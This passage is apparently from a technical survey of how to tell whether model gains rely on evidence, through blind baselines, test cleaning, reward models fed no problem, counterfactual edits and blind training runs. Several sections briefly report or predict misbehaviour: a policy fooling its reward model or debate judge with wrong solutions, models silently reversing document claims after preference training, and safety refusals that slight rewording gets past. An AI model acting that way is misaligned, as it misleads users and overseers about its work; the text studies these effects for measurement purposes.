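Without the images, the model's score on BLINK comes mostly from guessing, while on MathVerse the model keeps about two-thirds of its above-chance success without the diagrams. The 95% confidence intervals for the share kept, 0.09 to 0.45 on BLINK and 0.57 to 0.74 on MathVerse, do not overlap.

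The same correction lowers Asadi and colleagues' results, but they remain substantial. Calculated from their counts, GPT-5.1's mirage scores are 63% on MMMU-Pro, 67% on MedXpertQA-MM and 71% on MicroVQA. If chance is 25% on the four-option test and 20% on the two five-option tests, the corrected scores are 45%, 52% and 57%.

Corrected retention becomes unstable when the model scores barely above chance with the image. On one set of multiple-choice questions where chance was 26.8%, Ye and colleagues found that InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% with images and 20.5% without. Its corrected retention was −2.44, with an interval from about −18 to 6.5, which is too wide to be useful. The choice of chance level can matter just as much. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucinations, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% with images and 47.5% without. Its retention is 0.79 if chance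 is set at zero because the model writes its answer freely, but −0.26 if chance is set at 50% because the questions call for yes or no.

Real models also don't guess evenly. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, a 2026 study of legal multiple-choice tests, recommends subtracting what a model would score from its own tendency to favour certain answer positions, and treats the raw blind score as uninterpretable without this step.

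For an improvement, the subtraction from the opening section avoids the choice of chance level, which cancels when two models face the same questions. Asadi and colleagues' counts make it possible to try this on two generations of Gemini. These are the changes from Gemini-2.5-Pro to Gemini-3-Pro, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Gain with images | Gain without images | Evidence-dependent gain |
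|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | +13.0 | −5.0 | +18.0 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | +11.9 | −11.3 | +23.2 |
| MicroVQA | +5.3 | −12.8 | +18.1 |

The newer model scores higher than the older one with images and lower without them on all three tests. So a benchmark can be highly vulnerable to blind answering even when none of the latest improvement on it came from blind answering. The size of the gain that depends on the images is less certain, because Gemini-3-Pro may have refused to answer more often when it noticed the image was missing, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would show how much they affect the result.

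### Cleaning a test with its own blind scores

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models on the questions that seem to need an image:

1. Run every candidate model on the benchmark without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any available training data, and delete what it can answer too.
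4. Score the candidates, with images, on what remains.

They applied it to three benchmarks, leaving out the optional step.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

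The rule would delete much of even a perfect test, so deleting about three-quarters of each test is less damning than it sounds. If three models guess at random among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With four options, it is 58%.

Stricter rules for deletion reduce this waste. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) applies one to QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, by hiding the passage and dropping a question only if at least two of three models still answer it correctly. Guessing alone would remove 15.6% of the questions, but the filter removed 49.7%, so most of the removed questions are ones that models can answer without reading the passage. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) deletes a question when a panel of models averages at least two-thirds on it without seeing the image.

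The scores after cleaning are also hard to interpret. A model that ignores the images and always gives the same answer to the same question would score zero on the cleaned test, because B-Clean has deleted every question it answers correctly. A model that ignores the images and guesses at random each time would score about 20% on a five-option test. The three models scored from 15% to 23% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which could mean that they learn something from the images or only that their guesses vary. The remaining questions may also be unusually hard or have wrong answer keys.

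Asadi and colleagues report that cleaning changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. In both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro they are 1.1 points apart, or about five questions. On MedXpertQA-MM they were 0.4 points apart before cleaning and 2.0 after. Differences this small could easily arise by chance.

Cleaning a test against one set of models also gives little protection against other models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* describes filtering a test until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items with the question hidden. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and advise against using a cleaned test to judge models outside the original comparison.

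B-Clean is a poor tool for attributing a gain. If a developer cleans a test using both the base model and the trained one, both score zero without the image on the remaining questions. The gain without the image is then always zero, so the whole improvement appears to depend on the image. If the developer cleans with the base model alone, the trained model's score without the image can only match or exceed the base model's, which biases the result the other way. Keeping the full test and reporting both models' accuracy with and without the image avoids both problems.

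### Reward models without the question

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model or to choose the best of several answers. When a reward model judges whether a solution is correct, its evidence includes the problem being solved. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the problem and checked whether the scores changed.

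The researchers tested four reward models for mathematics: two from the Skywork-o1 family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two based on Llama-3.1-8B. Three are process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The fourth, one of the Llama models, is an outcome reward model, which gives the whole solution a single score. To measure changes in score, they collected 32 solutions to each problem in four datasets, from the school-level GSM8K to the competition-level OlympiadBench, and scored them with the smaller Skywork model. Deleting the problem changed the scores least. Deleting half the steps usually changed them more, and deleting all the steps except the final answer changed them most. Replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones also had a large effect, especially on GSM8K.

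The best-of-*N* test, in which a model writes *N* solutions and the reward model picks one, shows the practical consequences more clearly. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics datasets. The Qwen rows use a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with *N* = 16, and the Llama rows use a 1-billion-parameter general model with *N* = 8.

| Solver and reward model | No selection | Full input | Problem removed | Last half of steps removed | Wrong problem |
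|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen, Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| Llama, outcome model | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Llama, process model | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 29.7% | 23.2% |

With the problem removed, the reward models kept between 71% and 93% of the improvement from selection. The phrase "minimal impact" in the paper's abstract fits the Skywork models well but the Llama outcome model less well. The Llama model lost 3 points of its 10.4-point improvement and did no better than it did without the second half of every solution.

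When each solution was paired with a different problem, the benefit of selection shrank by about half for the smaller Skywork model and almost or entirely disappeared for the other three, as the last column of the table shows. The models' scores must therefore depend on the problem, which complicates Xu, Dong and colleagues' conclusion that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it answers the question. A reward model can probably do without the original problem because a worked solution repeats most of the numbers and conditions it needs from it. Ablation underestimates how much a model uses a piece of evidence whenever another part of the input contains the same information.

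The result still matters for training. In best-of-*N*, every candidate attempts the right problem, so a coherent solution is often correct. Training against the score can make coherence a less reliable sign of correctness. A model might learn to misstate the problem in its first line and then solve the easier version without a mistake, and a reward model that relies on the solution's statement of the problem could miss the change. Xu, Dong and colleagues did not train a model on these scores, so this is a prediction. But the debate-training experiment in the previous section had a similar failure, in which a model learned to convince its judge with wrong solutions. A developer can check for this failure by using a program to grade the final answers from before and after training. If the reward has risen much more than accuracy, the model may have improved mainly in presentation.

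Later work has applied the wrong-problem test to newer, general-purpose reward models, and it shows that the results can depend heavily on input formatting. *Poolwise* (2026) reports a "mismatch margin", which measures the effect of replacing the real prompt with a random one. For an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, the margin was 3.16, but it fell to 0.51 when the experimenters left out the formatting marker that ends the conversation. A researcher who made this formatting mistake could have concluded that the prompt hardly affected the model's scores.

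### When a missing piece confuses the model

The main objection to input ablation is that it tests a model on inputs unlike anything in its training. If every training question came with a photograph, a question with a grey rectangle instead is new to the model, and accuracy may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. Ahmed and colleagues argue formally that training adjusts a model's answers only on the inputs in its data, so if those inputs all include an image, the training objective does not constrain what the model does without one.

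The error can also go in the other direction. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model without an image behaves as if it had filled in the most likely image for the question. Its accuracy could then stay high on typical cases, even though it would have used a real image if given one. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that the model produces some mirages by answering from the text alone and others by forming something like a false image internally. They have not tested this hypothesis by intervening on the model.

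A common response is to remove the evidence in several ways and see whether the result holds. For the geometry model that Ye and colleagues trained with diagrams, the evidence-dependent gain is 20.2 points when they delete the test image and 21.9 when they replace it with a grey canvas. This agreement makes it less likely that the result is specific to one method of removal. It doesn't rule out confusion, since a missing image and a grey one may be equally unfamiliar to the model.

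Wrong images are a harder test than blanks because they look like normal input. Ahmed and colleagues used a black image, an image from another field, and a different image from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) also tests unrelated images alongside blank and noisy ones. These conditions don't measure quite the same thing, because a model can reject a black rectangle without understanding its content but has to compare the question with the picture to notice that an X-ray belongs to someone else. People also find same-field images harder to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 same-field cases, compared with 13 of 140 blank ones.

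Another reply is to make the altered input familiar by training on it. Ahmed and colleagues did this in two stages. They first trained part of the model to match questions with the right images. They then fine-tuned it on questions paired with real, blank and wrong images, with refusal as the target for blank and wrong images. Across 15 runs on 10 base models, the mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved wrong images from the same field. However, the models sometimes refused to answer when the image was right. For one base model, the rate of such refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four runs.

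This kind of retraining can remove the novelty of a blank image, but it changes the model, so the result no longer describes the original model. It can also produce a large evidence-dependent gain with no improvement in vision. On MMStar, a visual benchmark that Ahmed and colleagues did not train on, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy with the correct images changed by no more than one point. Suppose a model keeps its 60% accuracy with images but learns to refuse without them, so that its blind accuracy falls from 40% to 2%. The subtraction gives an evidence-dependent gain of 38 points, which is real progress in honesty but comes entirely from the refusals.

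Blind training also makes the blank condition familiar to the model. However, it cannot show how the original model used the evidence, and the retrained model may learn to rely on cues that the original never used.

An irrelevant-deletion control measures the disruption directly, without changing the model. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 50% when a researcher deletes the decisive paragraph from each document, but only to 64% when the researcher instead deletes an equally long paragraph that is irrelevant to the question. About 6 of the 20 points then seem to come from damaging the document, and the other 14 from losing the information. The end marker in *Poolwise* shows why such controls are worth running. Removing it changed the measurement more than sixfold, even though it carries no information about the prompt or the answer.

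Deleting an irrelevant part of the same size works as a control only if the researcher knows which parts are irrelevant and if deleting them is as disruptive as deleting the evidence. Deleting a decisive paragraph may leave later sentences referring to missing material, while the text can still make sense without an aside. When the evidence is a single image and the ablation removes all of it, there is no irrelevant part of the same size to delete.

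## Swapping the evidence for a version with a different answer

Suppose a paper reports a study of 40 patients. In a counterfactual substitution, researchers change 40 to 90 throughout the paper and ask the model again how many patients took part. If the model takes its answer from the paper, it should now answer 90.

Substituting the evidence is a stricter test than removing it. The model still receives a complete input, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, rejected removal because of that problem. Substitution also lets us predict the new answer. A random guess or a refusal counts as a change after a deletion, but only "90" counts as following the edited paper when 40 is changed to 90.

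Researchers use three kinds of pair:

- *A relevant change* alters the fact that decides the answer, and the answer should change to match.
- *An irrelevant change* alters the wording, or a fact the question does not concern, and the answer should stay the same.
- *A conflict with memory* makes the evidence contradict something the model already believes. The right response depends on the job. A summariser should report what the document says, but an adviser should probably point out the discrepancy.

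A model that ignores the evidence passes every test with an irrelevant change, so those tests mean little on their own. Xu and colleagues used both kinds in the distillation experiment described earlier. Training raised accuracy on paraphrased papers from 48.7% to 51.9%, almost the same gain as on the originals. On papers with the decisive fact changed, accuracy fell. The difference between the two gains measures how far they separated:

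*gain on edited papers* − *gain on original papers* = −5.3 − 3.4 = −8.7 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −12.4 to −5.1. A wrong answer on an edited paper could be a misreading, so Xu and colleagues also counted how often the model kept its old answer. Among questions it had answered correctly from the original paper, that rate rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. The trained model answered more of the originals correctly, so the two percentages have different denominators. As a share of all questions, the rate rose from about 10% to 19%.

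### Pair accuracy

Ye and colleagues built pairs of images in which the right answers are certain. In one pair, the first image shows eight labelled points on a grid, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point is at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second image, the same point is at (6, −1). It is still the lowest, but the answer is 6.

*Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model gets both members right:

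*pair accuracy* = (1/*N*) × sum over pairs of *C*(first) × *C*(second)

Here *N* is the number of pairs, and *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that ignores the image uses only the question, which is the same both times, so it gives the same answer twice.

| Answer the model gives both times | First image (correct: −1) | Second image (correct: 6) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
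| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product is zero in every case, so pair accuracy is zero, even though a model that always answers −1 is right on half the images. This holds if the model always gives its most likely answer. A model that picks at random between −1 and 6 would get both images right a quarter of the time, the most any blind guesser can achieve on such a pair.

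Pair accuracy also exaggerates gains compared with ordinary accuracy. If a model gets 70% of individual images right and its errors are independent, its pair accuracy is 49%. At 80%, its pair accuracy is 64%, so a 10-point gain becomes a 15-point one. Gains in pair accuracy are therefore comparable only with each other.

Ye and colleagues used such pairs to test what ordinary geometry training had improved in their 3-billion-parameter model. Pair accuracy rose by 14.3 points when an arrow marked the point to read, but by only 1.8 points when the model had to find a named point itself. The smaller change was statistically equivalent to no change within a margin of 5 points. After longer training that also updated the vision component, accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in another. Pair accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and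 41.3% in the same runs, even though many people would assume that this skill had produced the benchmark gain.

### Do models take a shortcut because it is there?

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested whether RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards, still relied on the shortcuts that a blind baseline finds when given the full input. Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa on SNLI, the inference dataset whose labels a classifier can often guess from the hypothesis alone, and on a related dataset about whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion.

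They then chose test examples that a shortcut could solve, meaning that either a model that wasn't shown the context or a simple model of word patterns had answered correctly. One author rewrote the context of 600 of these examples by hand so that the label changed, and the other labelled the rewritten examples without knowing the intended answer. In one example, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the edited version, the ox carries her across the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

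A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have repeated its old label and scored close to zero. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the edited SNLI examples and about 75% on the others, so it did use the context. It did so less well in some cases, and accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into one where the hypothesis follows. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test, so either the shortcuts still had some influence or the edited examples were harder.

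The following year, Elazar and colleagues ran a larger study, with 15 models, ten datasets and four tasks. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of a randomly chosen example. For inference tasks, a random premise should have nothing to do with the hypothesis, so a model that had answered "implies" or "contradicts" should switch to "neutral". Fine-tuned models switched 97% to 100% of these answers on RTE, a small inference dataset, but only 47% to 82% on MNLI, a larger one. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the models changed nearly all their answers, even though a blind baseline did very well. Strong shortcuts in the data were therefore a poor guide to whether the models relied on them.

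They also found that GPT-3 became more accurate but used the evidence less when given more worked examples in its prompt. The share of answers it changed on MNLI fell from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with three examples of each label.

Both studies tested models much weaker than today's. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on 39 open-weight models, including recent ones. Each question came with two nearly identical passages, one with the fact needed to answer and one without it. The model was supposed to answer from the first and decline with the second. Qwen3.6-27B declined only 6.4% of the time when it had the fact, but it answered 27.9% of the time when the fact was missing, and 56.6% with its reasoning mode on. The best model responded correctly to both passages 64.4% of the time. These models do use the passage, but many of them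 still answer when it lacks the necessary fact.

### Documents that contradict what a model knows

Evidence that conflicts with a model's memory is the hardest test, because the model would have given the old answer anyway. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on exam questions in health, economics and psychology. They kept 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, then had a language model write a plausible document supporting a wrong answer to each.

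The models accepted the document's answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the most likely to keep their own. Across this test and two older ones, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their responses to the user. Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks based on the false documents, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse. A score that records only which source the model followed would not capture this difference.

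A true document can also mislead. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) has 959 questions, such as what the minimum wage in California was on a given date. Each question comes with a correct document, a false one that differs from it only in the answer, and a true but off-target one about a different year, place or entity. The false and off-target documents support the same wrong answer. The table gives the average for six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on questions each model had answered correctly without a document.

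| Documents shown | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True but off-target | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| Correct, plus true but off-target | 0.9% |
| Correct, plus false | 21.0% |

When the correct and false documents appeared together, the models chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time if the false document came first and 3.9% if it came second. Wang and colleagues also told the models to use only documents that applied to the question and to decline if none did. This roughly halved the errors from off-target documents, but mostly because the models declined far more often, and it lowered accuracy even when the correct document was present.

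Alignment training itself can make models less faithful to documents they disagree with. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. Both members of a pair follow the same template and present their claim as the result of a large study, but one claim agrees with what models believe and the other contradicts it. Zahraei and colleagues subtracted the share of faithful summaries for contradicting documents from the share for agreeing ones. Here is that gap, in percentage points, at two stages of post-training:

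| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |

On safety-related documents that contradicted its beliefs, Tulu-3 70B's share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share that reversed the document's claim without telling the reader rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. A model has good reason not to repeat misinformation as fact, and Zahraei and colleagues accept a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer. A silent reversal, however, leaves the reader believing that the source makes the opposite claim, and a test that rewards only true statements could record it as an improvement in honesty.

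### Training models to follow documents

Training models to be faithful to documents makes them follow documents more often on some tests but not on others. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, compared several methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One method, Context-DPO, uses preference training to favour answers based on the document. It raised the model's score from 49.2% to 66.3% on ConFiQA, a test that uses counterfactual documents and was made by the method's creators. On FaithEval, which also uses counterfactual documents but is multiple-choice, the score fell from 52.0% to 37.5%. Much of what the model learned seems to have been specific to one kind of test.

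Other training has carried over better. In *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026), reinforcement learning on questions about advertising raised Qwen3-32B's score on FaithEval's counterfactual questions from 57.9% to 64.4%. But in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), post-training's effect on how much models relied on memory versus documents varied across model families, and rephrasing the question could also change this balance.

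These tests give credit for repeating what a false document claims, so a higher score necessarily means that the model follows false documents more often. Uzunoglu and colleagues graded answers against the truth instead in the Qwen3 experiment described earlier, which revealed the harm. Training with the same number of documents from unrelated subjects left the models less vulnerable to misleading documents, so the harm did not come from the added length of the input. A developer who wants a model to follow good documents and resist bad ones needs to measure the gain on each separately.

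Pairs can also be used for training. Xu and colleagues paired each training question with two papers that supported different answers, so no single answer was right for both. The model scored 51.9% on the original papers and 42.7% on the edited ones, compared with 52.4% and 39.2% after ordinary distillation. Paired training kept 85% of distillation's gain on the original papers and undid about two-thirds of its drop on the edited ones, but the untrained model still followed the edited papers more often, at 44.5%. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with improperly paired data. When answerable and unanswerable training examples came from different sources, models could learn to recognise the source instead of checking whether the passage contained the answer.

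### The same physics in words and in pictures

An irrelevant change can keep every fact the same and alter only how the facts are presented to the model. For SeePhys Pro, Xiang and colleagues had annotators put each of 1,000 physics problems into four versions that share an answer. The first is entirely text. The second moves the structure of the system, such as the layout of a circuit, into a diagram. The third also moves the labels and quantities into the diagram, and the fourth puts the whole problem into one image, with the statement handwritten.

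| | Text only | Structure in image | Quantities in image | Everything in image | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 49.2% | 46.1% | 38.7% | 35.8% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 32.9% | 23.8% | 23.2% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4% | 64.1% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 32.6% |
| School students | 54.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 56.0% | 49.0% |

The average drop is largest, at 7.4 points, when the quantities move into the diagram, so the models have more trouble reading values and matching them to the right objects than recognising the overall structure. The 100 Chinese high-school students, who worked on a subset of 200 problems, did slightly better with diagrams than without.

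GPT-5.4 beats GPT-5 by 25.6 points on the text version and by 29.8 points on the all-image version, so its improvement was not limited to problems stated in words. Its scores on the two versions still differ by 14.4 points.

Some of the inconsistency is probably due to chance, because the GPT models sampled their answers at random. Repeating the text version would show how much of the drop in the "all four correct" column comes from moving the facts into pictures and how much from unreliable problem-solving.

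### Refusals that depend on wording

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that safety fine-tuning can teach vision-language models to refuse based on surface words instead of what a request asks for. In the data they examined, some words with little bearing on a request's meaning appeared mainly in harmful requests, and others mainly in harmless ones. The fine-tuned models refused almost all the harmful requests in the original test, but slight rewording that kept the meaning could make them answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

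The original safety score revealed neither problem, because the test requests had the same regularities as the training data. Pairs of requests can expose both. The model should still refuse if researchers reword a harmful request without making it less harmful, and should stop refusing if they make it harmless with as few changes as possible. Chen and colleagues had more success with removing harmful knowledge from the model than with teaching it to refuse. A later section applies the same logic to a model's beliefs about its grader.

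### When the edit is at fault

A substitution can give the wrong result if the edit changes more, or less, than the researcher intended. Random swaps are especially prone to this. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs per dataset by hand, the expected label was right for every MNLI and RTE pair but for only 70% of the SNLI pairs, and they dropped SNLI. SNLI's sentences are image captions, and many mention "a man" or "a woman". Annotators assume that both sentences refer to the same person, so two unrelated captions often contradict each other.

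An edited document may still support the old answer somewhere. If an editor changes the number of patients in the abstract but misses a table, a model that gives the old number, 40, may have read it in the table. Xu and colleagues had validators look for such leftovers and reviewed the test pairs by hand. Wang and colleagues had two language models screen every question. The models flagged 266 questions, and a person removed 64 of them. In a final audit of 150 questions, both human reviewers approved all but one.

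Implausible edits cause a different error, because they can make a model that reads carefully look as if it ignores the document. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on their memory when the document was less plausible, and Luo and colleagues found that models flagged far-fetched claims much more often than subtle ones. This can also distort a measured gain, since a model that training has made better at spotting false claims will follow edited documents less often, even if it now reads ordinary ones more closely. Xu and colleagues' paraphrases show that their model had not simply become wary of altered wording, but they don't rule out that it had become warier of altered facts. Editing obscure or invented facts, about which the model has no prior belief, is a better control for that wariness.

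Edits written by a language model may contain regularities, such as a phrase that recurs wherever the answer has changed. A model trained on these pairs could learn to switch its answer whenever the phrase appears. Another blind baseline can test for this by measuring how well edited material can be told from the original. Ye and colleagues checked that simple classifiers could not distinguish the two images in a pair. Srikanth and Rudinger ran their word-pattern model on the edited examples, where it scored only 16% and 24%, so the edits had not introduced an easy new cue.

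Automatic checks catch some bad edits. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), one model judged each rewrite, another had one chance to correct those that failed, and the researchers discarded any that still failed. Some errors usually remain. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), human annotators judged 88% of the generated edits correct. If the other 12% leave the right answer unchanged, even a perfect reader will appear to miss about one edit in eight.

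Grading adds uncertainty when the output is free text. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned structured data into prose. The judge that agreed best with human ratings scored texts from counterfactual data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale, but scores from another judge model showed an effect three to four times as large. Questions with short answers that a program can check avoid this problem.

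For some questions, the evidence can't be cleanly edited to support a different answer. An editor can change the number of patients in a trial, but changing the stated reason for the trial's design would mean rewriting much of the paper. Changing a basic fact of arithmetic would make the rest of a proof incoherent. Xu and colleagues limited their main test to questions whose answer is a name, a value, a yes or no, a comparison or a short list, and the editor in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation* could declare an edit infeasible. Such limits make the tests cleaner, but they favour questions that depend on a single replaceable fact. If training improved a model's ability to weigh evidence scattered across a long document, a test built from these questions could miss the gain entirely.

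## Repeating the training without the evidence

Blind training is the most direct test of what caused a gain. Developers train the same starting model twice, with the same questions, reward and number of steps. One run includes the evidence. In the other, they delete it or replace it with a blank. They then test both models with the evidence present. The second model's improvement is the *blind-training gain*, and subtracting it gives the part of the improvement that needed the evidence during training:

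*contribution of the evidence to training* = *gain from normal training* − *blind-training gain*

Both models receive complete inputs at test time, which avoids the main objection to input ablation, that a blank can confuse the model. The method requires a second training run, and preferably several, since two runs of the same recipe rarely finish with the same score.

### Preference training without the pictures

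An influential early result, from 2024, concerns *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a kind of preference training that needs no separate reward model. Each training example has an image, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected one. DPO gives every answer an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely training has made it:

*r*(*image*, *answer*) = β × log(*new probability* / *old probability*)

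Both are probabilities of the answer given the image and the question. The old one comes from a frozen copy of the model before training, and β is a constant (0.1 in this case). DPO then minimises a loss:

*DPO loss* = −log σ(*r*(*image*, *chosen*) − *r*(*image*, *rejected*))

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. At the start of training, both rewards are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

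The same image appears in both terms of the loss, so the loss doesn't require the model to use it. For example, if the chosen answers tend to be more cautious, the model can lower the loss by becoming more cautious whatever the image shows.

In the *MDPO* experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference examples. They ran DPO once as usual and once with every image removed. They tested both models on MMHalBench, a hallucination test in which GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6. The model trained without images scored about the same or slightly higher. The images therefore seem to have contributed nothing to the gain from ordinary DPO, though that gain was small, from 2.11 to 2.28.

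Their remedy adds a term that holds the answer fixed and contrasts two images:

*image loss* = −log σ(*r*(*original image*, *chosen*) − *r*(*degraded image*, *chosen*))

The degraded image is a random crop of less than a fifth of the original. If training makes the chosen answer twice as likely with both images, the two rewards are equal and the image loss stays at 0.69. The loss falls only if training raises the answer's probability more with the original image than with the crop.

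Wang and colleagues also add an "anchor" term, −log σ(*r*(*original image*, *chosen*)), which discourages updates that make the chosen answer less likely than it was before training. DPO alone allows such a drop as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls even more.

| Bunny-v1.0-3B on MMHalBench | Score (0 to 6) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.11 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 0.56 |
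| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 0.53 |
| DPO and image loss | 2.50 | 0.48 |
| DPO, image loss and anchor | 2.96 | 0.42 |

The image loss adds 0.22 points to plain DPO and 0.60 points to DPO with the anchor. Its measured contribution therefore depends on the baseline, and the two additions work much better together than separately.

About half of the improvement over DPO came from questions with a false premise about the picture, one of the test's eight question types. A model that checks the picture should do better on these questions, and the score on them rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On another test, AMBER, the model mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the picture (67.4%, compared with 74.1% after DPO), so it may have avoided some hallucinations by saying less.

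### Training access against test access

Ye and colleagues carried out a fuller version of this experiment with reinforcement learning on geometry problems. The opening section gave the results for training with diagrams and with the question text alone. They also trained models with a uniform grey canvas in place of each diagram, and with a caption that the original, untrained model had written from the diagram without seeing the question. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model three times under each condition and tested it on 601 new problems. These are the average gains in percentage points:

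| Training questions came with | Gain, diagrams shown at test | Gain, no diagrams at test | Evidence-dependent gain | Share of normal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | 23.8 | 3.6 | 20.2 | 100% |
| Captions | 17.1 | 3.7 | 13.4 | 72% |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 4.4 | 9.3 | 57% |
| Grey canvases | 12.5 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 52% |

The last column divides each gain with diagrams at test by the 23.8 points from normal training.

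Both models that trained without any visual information have clearly positive evidence-dependent gains. They use diagrams at test time, but their improvement cannot have come from training on diagrams.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose solving a problem takes two steps, getting the measurements and then doing the algebra, and the chance of solving it is the product of the chances of getting each step right. The model reads the measurements correctly from 60% of diagrams, and without a diagram it guesses them correctly 10% of the time. Blind training doesn't change either rate, but it raises the model's success at algebra from 30% to 50%.

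| Invented example | Before | After blind training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With diagrams | 60% × 30% = 18% | 60% × 50% = 30% | 12 |
| Without diagrams | 10% × 30% = 3% | 10% × 50% = 5% | 2 |

The evidence-dependent gain is 10 points, even though the model reads diagrams exactly as well as it did before, because better algebra raises the score more when the measurements are right.

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect skills to carry over in this way in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained language models on text from different sources, then connected each model to the same kind of vision component. Models trained on text rich in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, did better on visual reasoning. Perception of fine detail depended more on the vision component and on later training with images. Blind training on geometry could plausibly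 improve visual reasoning and leave perception of fine detail unchanged.

Blind training could have raised scores just by teaching the model to state its answers in a form the grader could read, but this explains little of the gain. Ye and colleagues looked at the 497 problems on which the original model had already given a readable answer. On these problems, training on questions alone still recovered 54% of the normal gain, and training with grey canvases recovered 51%.

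Training a 7-billion-parameter model with grey canvases instead of diagrams recovered 78% of the normal gain. The original model solved 141 of the 601 problems, the model trained with diagrams solved 290, and the model trained with grey canvases solved 257. The 95% confidence interval for that 78% is 64% to 92%. It accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs, and there was only one run of each kind.

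A share like 57% or 78% is the part of the gain that was available without images. Normal training may still have reached the same score differently, perhaps by learning from the diagrams something that a blind run picks up from the wording. To find out whether the two models learned the same thing, a developer has to compare their skills one by one.

### Skills that a benchmark hides

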